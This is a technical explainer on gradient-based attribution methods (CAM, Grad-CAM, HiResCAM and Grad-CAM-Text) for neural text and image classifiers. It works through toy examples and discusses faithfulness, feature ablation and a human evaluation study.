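# Gradient attribution for hidden features in nonlinear text models: Grad-CAM-style methods and their faithfulness

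## What is a hidden feature, and when do the weights show its contribution?

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining a neural network's output. A network computes its output through a long chain of intermediate numbers, and an attribution method scores each input word or intermediate number for its contribution to the output. In gradient attribution, the score comes from a derivative, which is the rate at which the output changes when that number changes slightly.

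A hidden feature is an intermediate number that a network computes and its later layers use. In a network that sorts restaurant reviews into positive and negative, one hidden feature might be large whenever a review contains a phrase like "slow service". The layers between the features and the output are called the head. How hard it is to determine a feature's contribution depends mostly on the head. If the head is a single linear layer, its weights show what each feature contributes. A nonlinear head has no such weights, so methods in the style of Grad-CAM, a technique first made for image classifiers, use the derivative of the output with respect to the feature instead.

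### From words to features

*Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) described the design that later work treats as standard. The network first replaces each word with a word vector, a list of numbers (300 in Kim's model) that is similar for words with similar uses. A window a few words wide then slides along the text. At each position, the network multiplies each number in the window by the matching weight in a filter, which is a list of learned weights, and adds up the products to get a score. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) gives the intuition that the filter learns to pick out informative word sequences during training.

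A filter's score is a sum of one part per word, which makes it easy to inspect. In *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018) show a filter, from a classifier of electronics reviews, that gives "is extremely useful" a score of 9.5. The word "is" contributes 2.3, "extremely" 3.24 and "useful" 3.96. Replacing "extremely" with "not" changes the middle part to −3.4 and lowers the total to 2.86.

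Each filter has one score for every window in the text. Max-pooling keeps only each filter's largest score, and many versions then apply a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The resulting number is a feature, and it traces back to one phrase because it came from one window. Kim used windows of three, four and five words with 100 filters for each width, so a sentence of any length becomes a feature vector v of 300 numbers.

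The phrase behind a feature is not always informative, though, because max-pooling returns the highest-scoring window even when every window scores low. Jacovi and colleagues estimated a threshold for each filter below which its value carried no useful information about the class. On a set of movie reviews, they set every value below its threshold to zero. This removed roughly 44% of the pooled values, and the classifier performed slightly better.

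The head then turns v into one raw score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results over all classes.

### The linear case

Kim's head is one linear layer. For each class it holds one weight per feature and a constant, the bias b:

logit = w1·v1 + w2·v2 + … + wm·vm + b

Each feature appears in only one term of the logit, so the contribution of feature k to the class can be calculated directly as wk·vk, its weight times its value. The logit is the sum of these contributions plus the bias. Setting vk to zero lowers the logit by exactly wk·vk, whatever values the other features have.

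Softmax probabilities don't change when the same amount is added to every logit, so a feature affects the decision only through the difference between its weights. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, report a feature in a restaurant-review classifier with a weight of 0.209 for "positive" and 0.385 for "negative". If the feature's value is 2, it adds 0.418 to the "positive" logit and 0.77 to the "negative" logit, which moves the decision towards "negative" by 0.352. Someone who looked only at the "positive" weight would mistake the feature for evidence of a good review.

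### FIND: using the weights to repair a classifier

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues based a debugging procedure on this arithmetic. Their classifiers had 30 features and a linear head. For each feature, they drew a word cloud of the phrases that max-pooling had selected from the training texts, with larger type for higher feature values. Ten crowd workers per cloud said which class it suited, if any. The researchers compared the majority answer with the class that the feature's weights supported. If the two disagreed, they disabled the feature by multiplying its weights by zero. They then froze the filters and retrained the head on the original data.

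To test whether such judgements reflect a feature's effect on performance, the researchers trained classifiers on only 500 Yelp reviews, so that some features would be poor, and had workers rate every feature. They measured performance by macro F1, which averages over classes a score that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Disabling the ten best-rated features lowered macro F1 from 0.732 to 0.676, while disabling the ten worst-rated raised it to 0.743.

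Other tests involved flawed training data. In Biosbias, a set of short biographies, the classifier has to tell surgeons from nurses, and it learns to rely on gender because each occupation has a gender imbalance. The researchers measured bias by how far the error rates for men and for women differed from the overall error rate. After they disabled about 11 of the 30 features, this gap fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for false positives and from 0.338 to 0.149 for false negatives. Macro F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.934.

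In the second test, the classifier separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts and had learned to treat personal names such as "Keith" and "Schneider" as signs of atheism. Disabling about 14 features lowered macro F1 on posts from the same source from 0.853 to 0.828. On Religion, a collection of web pages where those names don't help, macro F1 rose from 0.731 to 0.799. Retraining makes both results a little harder to interpret, because some of the gain may come from the new weights on the remaining features.

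In one case, on a dataset of abusive language, the method widened the false-positive gap between the sexes from 0.232 to 0.303. Many features there responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. The workers reasonably marked the word clouds for those features as relevant to abuse, so the features stayed in the model. The problem was that one feature carried two patterns, not that reading the weights was a mistake. Jacovi and colleagues had already seen this in a filter trained on Yelp reviews. Most of the phrases it picked up were like "am so grateful", but 17% were like "go wrong when", which in those reviews nearly always follows "can't" or "won't".

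Later work applied the deletion of features by hand to language models, where the features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal state as a few active features out of many. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that removing 55 features judged irrelevant to profession raised accuracy on gender-balanced biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on the much larger Gemma-2-9B, where accuracy rose from 70.8% to 81.5%, or to 96.9% after they retrained the classifier. They still shortlist features by their weights in a linear predictor.

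### One more layer

A text classifier can have more than a single linear layer after its features. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) put a layer of 150 hidden units between the features and the logits. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the features and applies a ReLU. This layer ruled out the explanation method of Jacovi and colleagues, who had warned in a footnote that with nonlinear layers the contribution of each feature is "significantly harder to answer". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni used gradients instead and called their method Grad-CAM-Text.

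Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, because multiplying their weights gives a single weight for each feature and class. This no longer works with a ReLU between them, and a toy network small enough to check by hand shows why.

Take the text "not good food, slow service" and three filters, each two words wide. The first detects "not good" and gives v1 = 2. The second detects "good food" and gives v2 = 1. The third detects "slow service" and gives v3 = 0.5. The head has two hidden units and one output, y, the logit for "negative":

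h1 = ReLU(v1 − v2) = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1

h2 = ReLU(v2 + v3 − 1) = ReLU(1 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.5

y = 2·h1 + h2 = 2 + 0.5 = 2.5

The weights are invented for easy arithmetic, but a trained network could plausibly learn a feature like h1. The feature is positive only when "not good" is stronger than "good food", so it works as a crude check for negation.

No single weight gives the contribution of v2, because v2 reaches the output by two routes. It lowers the logit through h1 (weight −1 in, 2 out) and raises it through h2 (weight 1 in, 1 out). Each route has an effect only while its ReLU is above zero, which also depends on the other features. In a review that praised the "good food" and never said "not good", v1 would be zero, so h1 would be zero and v2 would no longer lower the logit through it. The effect of "good food" on the logit would change even though the network's weights stayed the same.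 A feature's contribution is therefore defined only for a particular text and a particular kind of change.

### Small changes and removals

One option is to consider a tiny change. The partial derivative of y with respect to vk, written ∂y/∂vk, is the change in y per unit of change in vk, as the change shrinks towards zero and all other features stay fixed:

∂y/∂vk = limit, as ε → 0, of [y(vk + ε) − y(vk)] / ε

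The gradient is the list of these derivatives, one per feature. Multiplying a feature's derivative by its value gives gradient times activation, the basic score in this family of methods. For a linear head, the derivative is wk for every text, so gradient times activation equals weight times value. For a nonlinear head, the derivative varies from text to text and describes the network only near the text being explained.

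The other option is to take the feature away altogether. Its removal effect, also called the ablation effect, is the output with the feature intact minus the output with the feature set to a baseline:

removal effect of k = y(v) − y(v with vk set to its baseline)

The baseline is the value that represents the feature's absence, usually zero. Zero is debatable for a max-pooled feature because, as Jacovi and colleagues found, a text without the relevant phrase often still produces a weak accidental value. An average over many texts might then be a more natural baseline. The choice changes the result even when the head is linear. The removal effect is wk·vk if the baseline is zero, and wk times (vk minus the average) if the baseline is the average. Still, the finding that a classifier performs no worse when its weak values are set to zero supports using zero, at least on that dataset.

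*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of features inside the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, uses both attribution and ablation. Attribution is a local linear approximation to the effect of turning a feature off. Ablation measures the full effect, including any nonlinear part, by clamping the feature to zero and running the model again. Ablation is much slower because it takes a separate run for every active feature at every position in the text, so the researchers often used attribution to decide which features to ablate. The two numbers are identical when the head is linear and the baseline is zero, but they can differ when the head is nonlinear.

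### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, so when two scores differ, it is a mistake to prefer one because it makes more sense. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction.

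They argue that human judgement can measure only plausibility, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In the toy network, most readers would expect "slow service" to count heavily towards a negative review, but that expectation comes from knowing about restaurants, so a score that matches it is not necessarily faithful. FIND avoids this problem by having workers judge what a feature ought to be used for and using the weights to determine what it was actually used for.

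A more direct test is to remove the parts that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests usually assume that the parts contribute independently. This assumption holds by construction for a linear head, but it fails in the toy network because v1 and v2 share a ReLU, so the effect of removing one depends on the value of the other. This is one reason they want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary with the model, the task and even the individual input, and to stop looking for single counterexamples.

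How to measure the quality of explanations is still unsettled. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, keeps the same two terms and adds utility, which is whether an explanation helps someone achieve their goal. The thesis also tests whether existing measures of faithfulness for models' written reasoning are reliable.

### What sets a feature off, and what it does

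Asking what a feature does can mean asking which words make it large, or what happens to the output when it is large. In the convolutional classifier, max-pooling shows which words made the feature large, and the head determines its effect on the output. FIND needed both because a mismatch between the words and the effect was the sign of a suspect feature.

In large language models, what activates a feature can be very different from what the feature does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that activates mostly on sentences about business and competition but promotes the idea of war in the output. The two are related, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but no one could guess either from the other. Across several models, descriptions written from the texts that activate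 a feature were generally better at predicting what would activate it and worse at predicting its effect on the model's output.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features of two Gemma-2 models on both counts and found that features rarely score high on both. One feature in an early layer responded strongly to the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had no useful effect on the text, and turning it up high made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature in a later layer scored zero as a detector of its own top words, yet turning it up produced fluent sentences about hair.

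A gradient score takes a hidden feature's value as given and measures how the head's output depends on it. The score doesn't show what the feature represents, and it can be computed just as well for a feature whose word cloud nobody can interpret.

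## How does Grad-CAM replace a weight with a gradient?

Grad-CAM is based on an older technique, class activation mapping (CAM), which explains image classifiers whose head is a single linear layer. CAM multiplies each feature by its weight in that layer. Grad-CAM replaces the weight with a gradient, so it also works when the head has several layers. But it first averages each gradient over all positions in the input, and this can assign importance to parts of the input that the network doesn't use.

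### Class activation mapping

A convolutional image classifier slides its filters over a picture much as Kim's network slides them over a sentence. In the last convolutional layer, each filter produces a value at every position on a coarse grid, often 14 by 14, and these values form its feature map. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) uses networks with only two steps after this layer. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its average, and one linear layer turns the averages into logits.

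Let Ak(p) be the value of feature map k at position p, Z the number of positions, and wk the weight from map k to the class. Zhou and colleagues leave out the bias, so the logit is

y = Σk wk · [(1/Z) Σp Ak(p)]

Averaging and weighting are both linear, so doing them in the opposite order gives the same result:

y = (1/Z) Σp [Σk wk·Ak(p)]

The expression in brackets is the CAM score of position p, a weighted sum of all the feature maps at that position. The average of these scores is the logit, so CAM divides the logit exactly among the positions, just as multiplying each weight by its feature's value divides a linear head's logit among the features. Stretching the grid of scores to the size of the picture gives a heat map.

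Many classifiers of the time instead had several fully connected layers, in which every unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. Zhou and colleagues had to remove those layers and retrain the networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this raised the share of photographs whose top-ranked label was wrong from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet brought its error down to 44.9%.

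### A signed score for each word

*Combining vagueness detection with deep learning to identify fake news* (Guélorget, Icard et al., 2021) applies the same arithmetic to text, in a classifier that sorts news articles into "biased" and "legitimate". The network has three convolutional layers, each with 128 filters that span five tokens (words or punctuation marks), followed by average pooling and one linear layer. Padding at both ends of the text keeps the output of every convolutional layer as long as the text, so each token has its own position in the last convolutional layer. The score of token t for a class is Σk wk·Ak(t).

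For example, a model might read the text "good food slow service" with two filters, one for praise and one for complaints. The praise map is (4, 2, 0, 0) and the complaint map is (0, 0, 3, 5). If their weights for the class "negative" are −1 and 2, the four words score −4, −2, 6 and 10. The logit is the average of these scores, 2.5.

The signs are useful because they separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Guélorget and colleagues contrast this with attention scores, which run from 0 to 1 and show that a word is influential but not which class it supports.

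However, each score belongs to a position in the last layer, which depends on more than one word. With three layers of width five, it depends on 13 tokens, the word itself and six on either side. In "hardly a scandal", the score on "scandal" could depend heavily on "hardly". Guélorget and colleagues limited this mixing by starting from word vectors that are the same in every context. Vectors from a model such as BERT already include information from neighbouring words before the first filter is applied.

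### Putting the gradient in place of the weight

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted heat maps from networks with several fully connected layers, without rebuilding or retraining them. In such a network no single weight connects a feature map to a class, so they calculated a substitute from the gradient. After running the network on a picture, they take the derivative of the class's logit with respect to every value in every feature map and average the derivatives over the positions of each map:

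αk = (1/Z) Σp ∂y/∂Ak(p)

This αk does the work of CAM's wk. The score of position p is the weighted sum of the feature maps, followed by a ReLU:

Grad-CAM score at p = ReLU(Σk αk·Ak(p))

In these formulas, y can be any number in the network that has a derivative with respect to the feature maps, not only a class logit. Selvaraju and colleagues also applied the method to the words of image captions.

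They added the ReLU to keep only the regions that count in favour of the class, reasoning that negative regions probably belong to other classes. To test this choice, they drew a box around the brightest region of each map and compared it with the object's true location. The error was 59.7% with the ReLU and 75.0% without it. Using the largest gradient instead of the average gave a similar error of 60.0%. This test measures how well a map finds objects, not whether it reflects what the network used. For text, the ReLU has an obvious drawback because it deletes the words that count against the class.

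For a network that CAM can handle, Grad-CAM gives the same map up to a constant. The logit of such a network is y = Σk wk · (1/Z) Σp Ak(p), and differentiating it with respect to one value gives

∂y/∂Ak(p) = wk/Z

The position p doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the derivative is the same at every position and its average is also wk/Z. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM score is therefore the CAM score divided by Z. The software removes this constant factor when it rescales the map for display. In the restaurant example, Z is 4, the two weights become −0.25 and 0.5, and the word scores are −1, −0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The ReLU then sets the scores for "good" and "food" to zero.

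### What the gradient is in a ReLU head

When the head consists of linear layers and ReLUs, the gradient can be written out in terms of the weights. A ReLU unit is active if its input is above zero, and its derivative is then 1. The output of an inactive unit stays at zero after any small enough change, so its derivative is 0. By the chain rule, a path from a feature to the output contributes the product of the weights along it if every unit on the path is active, and nothing otherwise. The derivative is the sum of these contributions:

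∂y/∂vk = sum, over all active paths from vk to y, of the product of the weights on the path

*Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (Balduzzi and Ghifary, 2015) gives this result for networks of linear and ReLU units in general. *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau, 2024) derives the corresponding formula for Grad-CAM's αk.

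The toy network from the previous section computes y = 2·ReLU(v1 − v2) + ReLU(v2 + v3 − 1). For "not good food, slow service", with features of 2, 1 and 0.5, both ReLUs are active, so both paths from v2, the feature for "good food", count:

∂y/∂v2 = (−1)·2 + 1·1 = −1

If the review doesn't contain "not good", only the second path is active and the derivative is 1·1 = +1, so the feature's score changes sign.

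Balduzzi and Ghifary describe a ReLU network as a large set of linear networks, one for each combination of active units. The input determines which combination is active, and the gradient gives the weights of that linear network. For the original review, the toy network reduces to

y = 2·v1 − v2 + v3 − 1 = 4 − 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 2.5

This formula is exact for the review and for any change that leaves both units active, but it no longer holds once a unit switches on or off. The text classifier of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni has 150 hidden units, so it has up to 2^150 combinations of active and inactive units. Selvaraju and colleagues accordingly call αk a "partial linearization" of the layers above the feature maps.

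### The cost of averaging

Grad-CAM multiplies a whole feature map by one number, αk, which is the gradient averaged over positions. This is harmless if the head weights all positions equally, as it does after average pooling. If the head has a separate weight for each position, the average may not match any of them.

Suppose a feature map has two positions, with values 4 and 2, and a linear head gives them weights 3 and −1. The first position adds 12 to the logit and the second subtracts 2. The average weight is 1, so Grad-CAM scores the positions 4 and 2, and the second appears to support the class. If the second position's weight were 0 instead of −1, it would add nothing to the logit, but the average weight would be 1.5 and its Grad-CAM score would be 3.

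Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, proposed leaving the average out. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each value by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps:

HiResCAM score at p = Σk ∂y/∂Ak(p) · Ak(p)

This is gradient times activation, summed over all the features at one position. Draelos and Carin prove that it is exact at the last convolutional layer if a single linear layer follows. The logit is then a sum with one term for each feature map and position, plus a bias:

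y = Σp Σk wk(p)·Ak(p) + b

The derivative of the logit with respect to Ak(p) is wk(p), so the HiResCAM score at p is Σk wk(p)·Ak(p), which is what position p adds to the logit. The scores sum to the logit minus the bias, and setting every feature at p to zero lowers the logit by exactly the score at p. In the two-position example, HiResCAM gives the correct scores, 12 and −2.

If the head begins with average pooling, wk(p) is wk/Z everywhere, and CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree apart from the constant and the ReLU. Several well-known image networks, including the ResNet and DenseNet families, have this form, so Draelos and Carin had to train variants of these two families without average pooling to compare the methods. They then measured the distance between each method's map and the true contributions on photographs with 20 kinds of object. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to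 3.03, depending on the object and the network. HiResCAM's distance was 0, but this follows from the proof and is not separate evidence for the method.

People often found Grad-CAM's maps more plausible, although the other method's maps are provably the faithful ones. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps, one from each method, and asked which map focused more on the object. The workers chose Grad-CAM's more often for most kinds of object, and by 80% to 13% for sofas. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Draelos and Carin argue that such overlap doesn't measure whether an explanation is correct, because a network might recognise trains by the tracks, and a faithful map would then highlight the tracks. The same objection applies to the box test that Selvaraju and colleagues used to justify the ReLU.

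The proof requires that only one layer follow the feature maps. With several fully connected layers, one ReLU unit may combine several positions, so the logit is no longer a fixed sum with a separate term for each position. Draelos and Carin state that neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee in this case, and they knew of no gradient method with a guarantee for every architecture. For sensitive applications, they recommend choosing a network for which CAM or HiResCAM is exact.

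### A classifier that ignores part of the picture

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the averaging step on a network with several fully connected layers. They used a version of the image classifier VGG16 whose last feature maps were 14 by 14, and held every weight leading out of the bottom nine rows at zero. Filters just above the boundary still take in some of the picture below it, so only the bottom 24% of the image has no influence at all. The network still learned to classify ImageNet photographs reasonably well. Its first guess was correct 66.5% of the time, against 71.5% for the same network without the restriction.

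They then made 200 test images with an animal in the usable part and another of the same kind in the ignored part. Half were splices of two photographs and half came from an image generator. For each heat map, they divided the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared values) of the ignored part by that of the whole map. Grad-CAM's share was 22.7% on the spliced images and 21.6% on the generated ones, with wide variation between images, while HiResCAM's was 0 on both.

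These percentages are not shares of the highlighted area, and a perfectly even heat map would score about 49%, the square root of 24%. Grad-CAM's maps were fainter in the ignored region than elsewhere, but far from blank. Nobody had trained this network to fool Grad-CAM, although that is also possible.

AblationCAM, another method in the comparison, uses no gradients. It finds a feature map's weight by setting the whole map to zero and measuring the drop in the logit. Its share of the ignored region was still about 21%. The problem therefore comes from applying one weight to an entire map, and a better way of finding that weight wouldn't fix it.

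Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that, in a simpler network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM gives a positive score, on average over the weights, to any part of the ignored region that isn't blank. This is weaker evidence than the trained network provides. The final ReLU sets negative scores to zero, so even scores spread evenly around zero would have a positive average afterward.

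HiResCAM's zero is only weak evidence that its map is accurate. If the output doesn't depend on a value, the derivative with respect to that value is zero, and so is the derivative times the value, however many layers the head has. A map with 1 at every used location and 0 at every unused one would also pass this test. Getting the size right at a used location is much harder, and the experiment can't check this because it has no reference values for those locations. The proof of exactness doesn't cover the masked network either, because that network has three fully connected layers.

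The zeros can mislead too. HiResCAM's map is zero in the bottom nine rows of the grid, which cover 61% of the picture after stretching. Only 24% of the picture has no influence, so HiResCAM also blanks out more than a third of the picture, an area that can affect the output through filters higher up. The zeros are correct for the feature maps, but it is a mistake to assume that a grid position depends only on the patch of picture behind it. It can depend on a wider area, just as a score on one word in the news classifier can depend on twelve other words.

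### One value per filter or one per token

Text classifiers in Kim's style avoid the averaging problem because max-pooling leaves one value per filter. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's Grad-CAM-Text scores phrases by combining this pooled value with the derivative taken with respect to it, so there are no positions to average over. Zhou and colleagues preferred average pooling for images because max-pooling rewards a network for detecting only the most distinctive part of an object. For text, selecting only one part is convenient because it ties each feature to one phrase.

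It matters that the derivative is taken after the pooling. Before the pooling, each filter still has a value for every window. In the toy network, the filter for "slow service" has the value 0.5 in that window and might have 0.3 for "food slow". The text has four windows of two words. The derivative is 1 for "slow service", which has the highest value, and 0 for the other three windows, so the average is 0.25. If applied before the pooling, the image version of Grad-CAM would multiply each value by this average. It would score "slow service" 0.125 and "food slow" 0.075, even though max-pooling discards "food slow". HiResCAM would score them 0.5 and 0. Gradient times activation after the pooling also gives 0.5 for "slow service".

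Averaging the gradients across tokens is also harmless when the model uses average pooling, even if the layers after the pooling are nonlinear. If the news classifier had a ReLU layer after its pooling step, a feature's derivative would still be the same at every token, because the head would receive only the feature's average. The scores would no longer divide the logit exactly, but this would be due to the ReLU layer rather than the gradient averaging.

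In a transformer language model, a feature has a value at every token, and the later layers don't treat all tokens alike. For example, a feature might be active on both occurrences of "good" in "the soup was good but the service was not good". The derivative of some output with respect to the feature could well be positive at the first occurrence and negative at the second, but averaging over tokens would give both the same weight and so the same sign. Anyone who adapts Grad-CAM to a transformer has to decide whether to average the derivatives over tokens or avoid this particular error by keeping a separate derivative for each token.

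## How does Grad-CAM-Text score the phrases a classifier relies on?

Grad-CAM-Text scores the phrases that max-pooling selects from a text. It multiplies each feature's value by its derivative, keeps only the products that support a chosen class, and converts them into scores for words and phrases. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni developed it for an experiment in which people judged nine explanation methods. People could often guess the classifier's prediction from the phrases, but this is only weak evidence that the classifier relied on them.

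### Why a hidden layer needed a new method

The earlier technique of Jacovi and colleagues first assigns each filter to the class for which it has the largest weight in the linear head. The researchers then run the classifier on many texts and set each filter's threshold at the lowest value above which the classifier predicts the filter's class at least 75% of the time. To explain a prediction, they list only the phrases whose values pass their filters' thresholds.

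This doesn't work for Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's network because it has a hidden layer. The network has 150 filters, 50 for each width of two, three and four words. Each filter feeds into every hidden unit and has no weight of its own for any class. Jacovi and colleagues had suggested gradient-based methods for networks like this, and Grad-CAM-Text is one of those methods.

As another way around the problem, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni trained decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no tests on the feature values, to imitate the head. The trees reproduced the classifiers' predictions with a macro F1 of 0.82 to 0.89. However, imitating the better of two classifiers for Amazon product reviews took more than 5,500 nodes per class. The phrases taken from a tree also explain the tree's prediction, which sometimes differs from the network's.

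Jiechieu Kameni and Tsopze (2020), in *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets*, used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes shares of the output back through the layers. They then switched features off to find which supporting phrases were necessary or sufficient. A phrase is necessary if the decision changes without it, and a set of phrases is sufficient if the decision stays the same when all the other supporting phrases are switched off. This directly tests how the phrases affect the network's decision, which Grad-CAM-Text doesn't do.

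### From derivatives to phrases

Let y be the logit of the class to explain and vk the pooled value of filter k. Grad-CAM-Text first calculates an effect for each filter:

Ek = max(∂y/∂vk, 0) · vk

The filters end in a ReLU, so vk is never negative and the derivative alone determines the sign of the product. Replacing negative derivatives with zero therefore removes every feature that would lower the logit if it increased, leaving the positive part of gradient times activation.

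The next step gives each word the sum of the effects of all the selected phrases that contain it:

score of word w = sum of Ek over all filters k whose selected phrase contains w

A phrase's score is the sum of its words' scores. The explanation consists of the highest-scoring phrases that don't overlap. To find counter-evidence, the phrases that count against the class, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni replace max with min in the formula for Ek and drop the minus sign.

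In the toy network, y = 2·ReLU(v1 − v2) + ReLU(v2 + v3 − 1), the derivative for "good food" in "not good food, slow service" is −1, as before. The features for "not good" and "slow service" each have a single path to the output, so their derivatives are 1·2 = 2 and 1·1 = 1.

| Phrase | Value | Derivative | Product | Effect after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| good food | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
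| slow service | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The words "not" and "good" each score 4, "food" scores 0, and "slow" and "service" each score 0.5. The phrase scores are then 8 for "not good", 4 for "good food" and 1 for "slow service". "Good food" is dropped because it overlaps with the higher-scoring "not good", so the explanation consists of "not good" and "slow service".

For counter-evidence, only "good food" has an effect, which is 1. The words "good" and "food" each score 1, so "good food" scores 2.

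### Where the phrase scores go wrong

The score of 4 for "good food" is misleading. That phrase's feature lowers the logit for "negative", so clipping sets its effect to 0. The phrase scores 4 only because it shares the word "good" with "not good", and it scores higher than "slow service", whose feature raises the logit.

The rule against overlaps removes the mistake in this example, but it can also make matters worse. Suppose the network had a fourth filter, four words wide, that selected "not good food slow" and had no influence on the output. The words in that phrase score 4, 4, 0 and 0.5, for a total of 8.5. The phrase would rank first, ahead of "not good", and would exclude both useful phrases from the list because it overlaps with them. The highlighted words would still include "not good", so a reader might not be badly misled about the text. But anyone who used the list to identify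 the important hidden features would choose the fourth filter, which doesn't affect the output.

The sums also favour long phrases. Each word receives the phrase's whole effect rather than a share of it, so a phrase that overlaps with no other scores its effect times its length. In an appendix, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni list the phrases the method chose for four texts. Of the 30 phrases, 27 are four tokens long, although only a third of the filters are that wide. This may be partly because wider filters produce larger values.

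None of this affects the score of an individual feature. Ek is more useful than the phrase score for finding what a hidden feature contributes, and the product before clipping is more useful still.

### What the clipping hides

Without clipping, the three products in the example add up to 4 − 1 + 0.5 = 3.5, but the logit is 2.5. The difference is the −1 in the linear formula that the network reduces to for this text, y = 2·v1 − v2 + v3 − 1. For any head of linear layers and ReLUs, the products before clipping add up to the logit minus the bias of the linear formula that applies to the text. This bias depends on which hidden units are active, whereas a linear head has the same bias for every text. If the second hidden unit in the example were inactive, the formula would be y = 2·v1 − 2·v2, which has no bias.

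After clipping, the effects add up to 4.5, and the word scores add up to 9 because each effect counts once for every word in its phrase. Neither total has a simple relation to the logit, so the scores can be used only for ranking, not for reporting what percentage of the prediction "not good" accounts for.

Grad-CAM for images applies its ReLU after adding up the feature maps, so evidence for and against the class can cancel out. Grad-CAM-Text applies the ReLU to each feature before adding. In the example, "good" scores 4, but it would score 4 − 1 = 3 if the ReLU came after the sum.

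Keeping only positive evidence is reasonable when the aim is to show what supports a prediction. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020), which presents predictions as graphs of arguments, uses Grad-CAM instead of LRP for a graph that contains only support. But a phrase with mixed evidence can then look like strong support for opposing classes.

Grad-CAM-Text can list the same phrase as evidence both for and against a class. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, the classifier rated a review of a kitchen utensil positive with a probability of only 0.514. "Hope this helps someone" is among Grad-CAM-Text's five best phrases for "positive" and also among its five best against it. Several filters may have selected those words, some with positive derivatives and some with negative ones, or the words may have gained scores from overlapping phrases. A single signed score would have shown whether the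 phrase counted more for or against "positive".

The positive list also includes "comfortably in my hand", although the reviewer had complained that the handles "didn't fit comfortably in my hand". The phrase misrepresents the review, but it may accurately explain the classifier's prediction. The widest filters cover four tokens, so the filter that selected this phrase couldn't include the negation before it. If the filter's feature raised the logit for "positive", a faithful explanation should include the phrase.

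A less visible problem is that the formula uses the logit of one class, while the decision depends on the differences between logits. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues describe a restaurant-review feature that raised both logits, but "negative" more than "positive". Grad-CAM-Text would list its phrase as evidence for "positive" and not as counter-evidence. With two classes, taking the derivative of one logit minus the other would solve this. The problem matters for the experiment because Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni showed participants the evidence against the predicted class as evidence for the other classes, and the two are not always the same.

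### Testing the explanations on people

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni compared Grad-CAM-Text and the decision trees with two random baselines, one that picked words and one that picked phrases, and with five versions of existing methods. One was LIME, which repeatedly deletes words from the text and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the prediction. The other four were word and phrase versions of LRP and of DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the text with a blank reference input.

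The classifiers sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, and abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. For each dataset and each of three tasks, the researchers used 100 texts, half of which the classifier had misclassified. The study had 367 participants for the reviews and 121 for the abstracts. Three crowd workers answered each question about a review. One person with a background in a relevant subject answered each question about an abstract, because crowd workers might not know the field.

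Confident answers scored 1 if right and -1 if wrong, and unsure answers scored 0.5 if right and -0.5 if wrong. In two of the tasks, participants could also state no preference, which scored 0.

In the task where Grad-CAM-Text did best, participants saw only the top three pieces of evidence and guessed the class of the text. An answer counted as correct if it matched the classifier's prediction, even when that prediction was wrong. Every prediction in this task had a probability above 0.9.

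| Method | Reviews, all | Reviews, misclassified | Abstracts, all | Abstracts, misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Decision trees | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| LRP, phrases | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Random phrases | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

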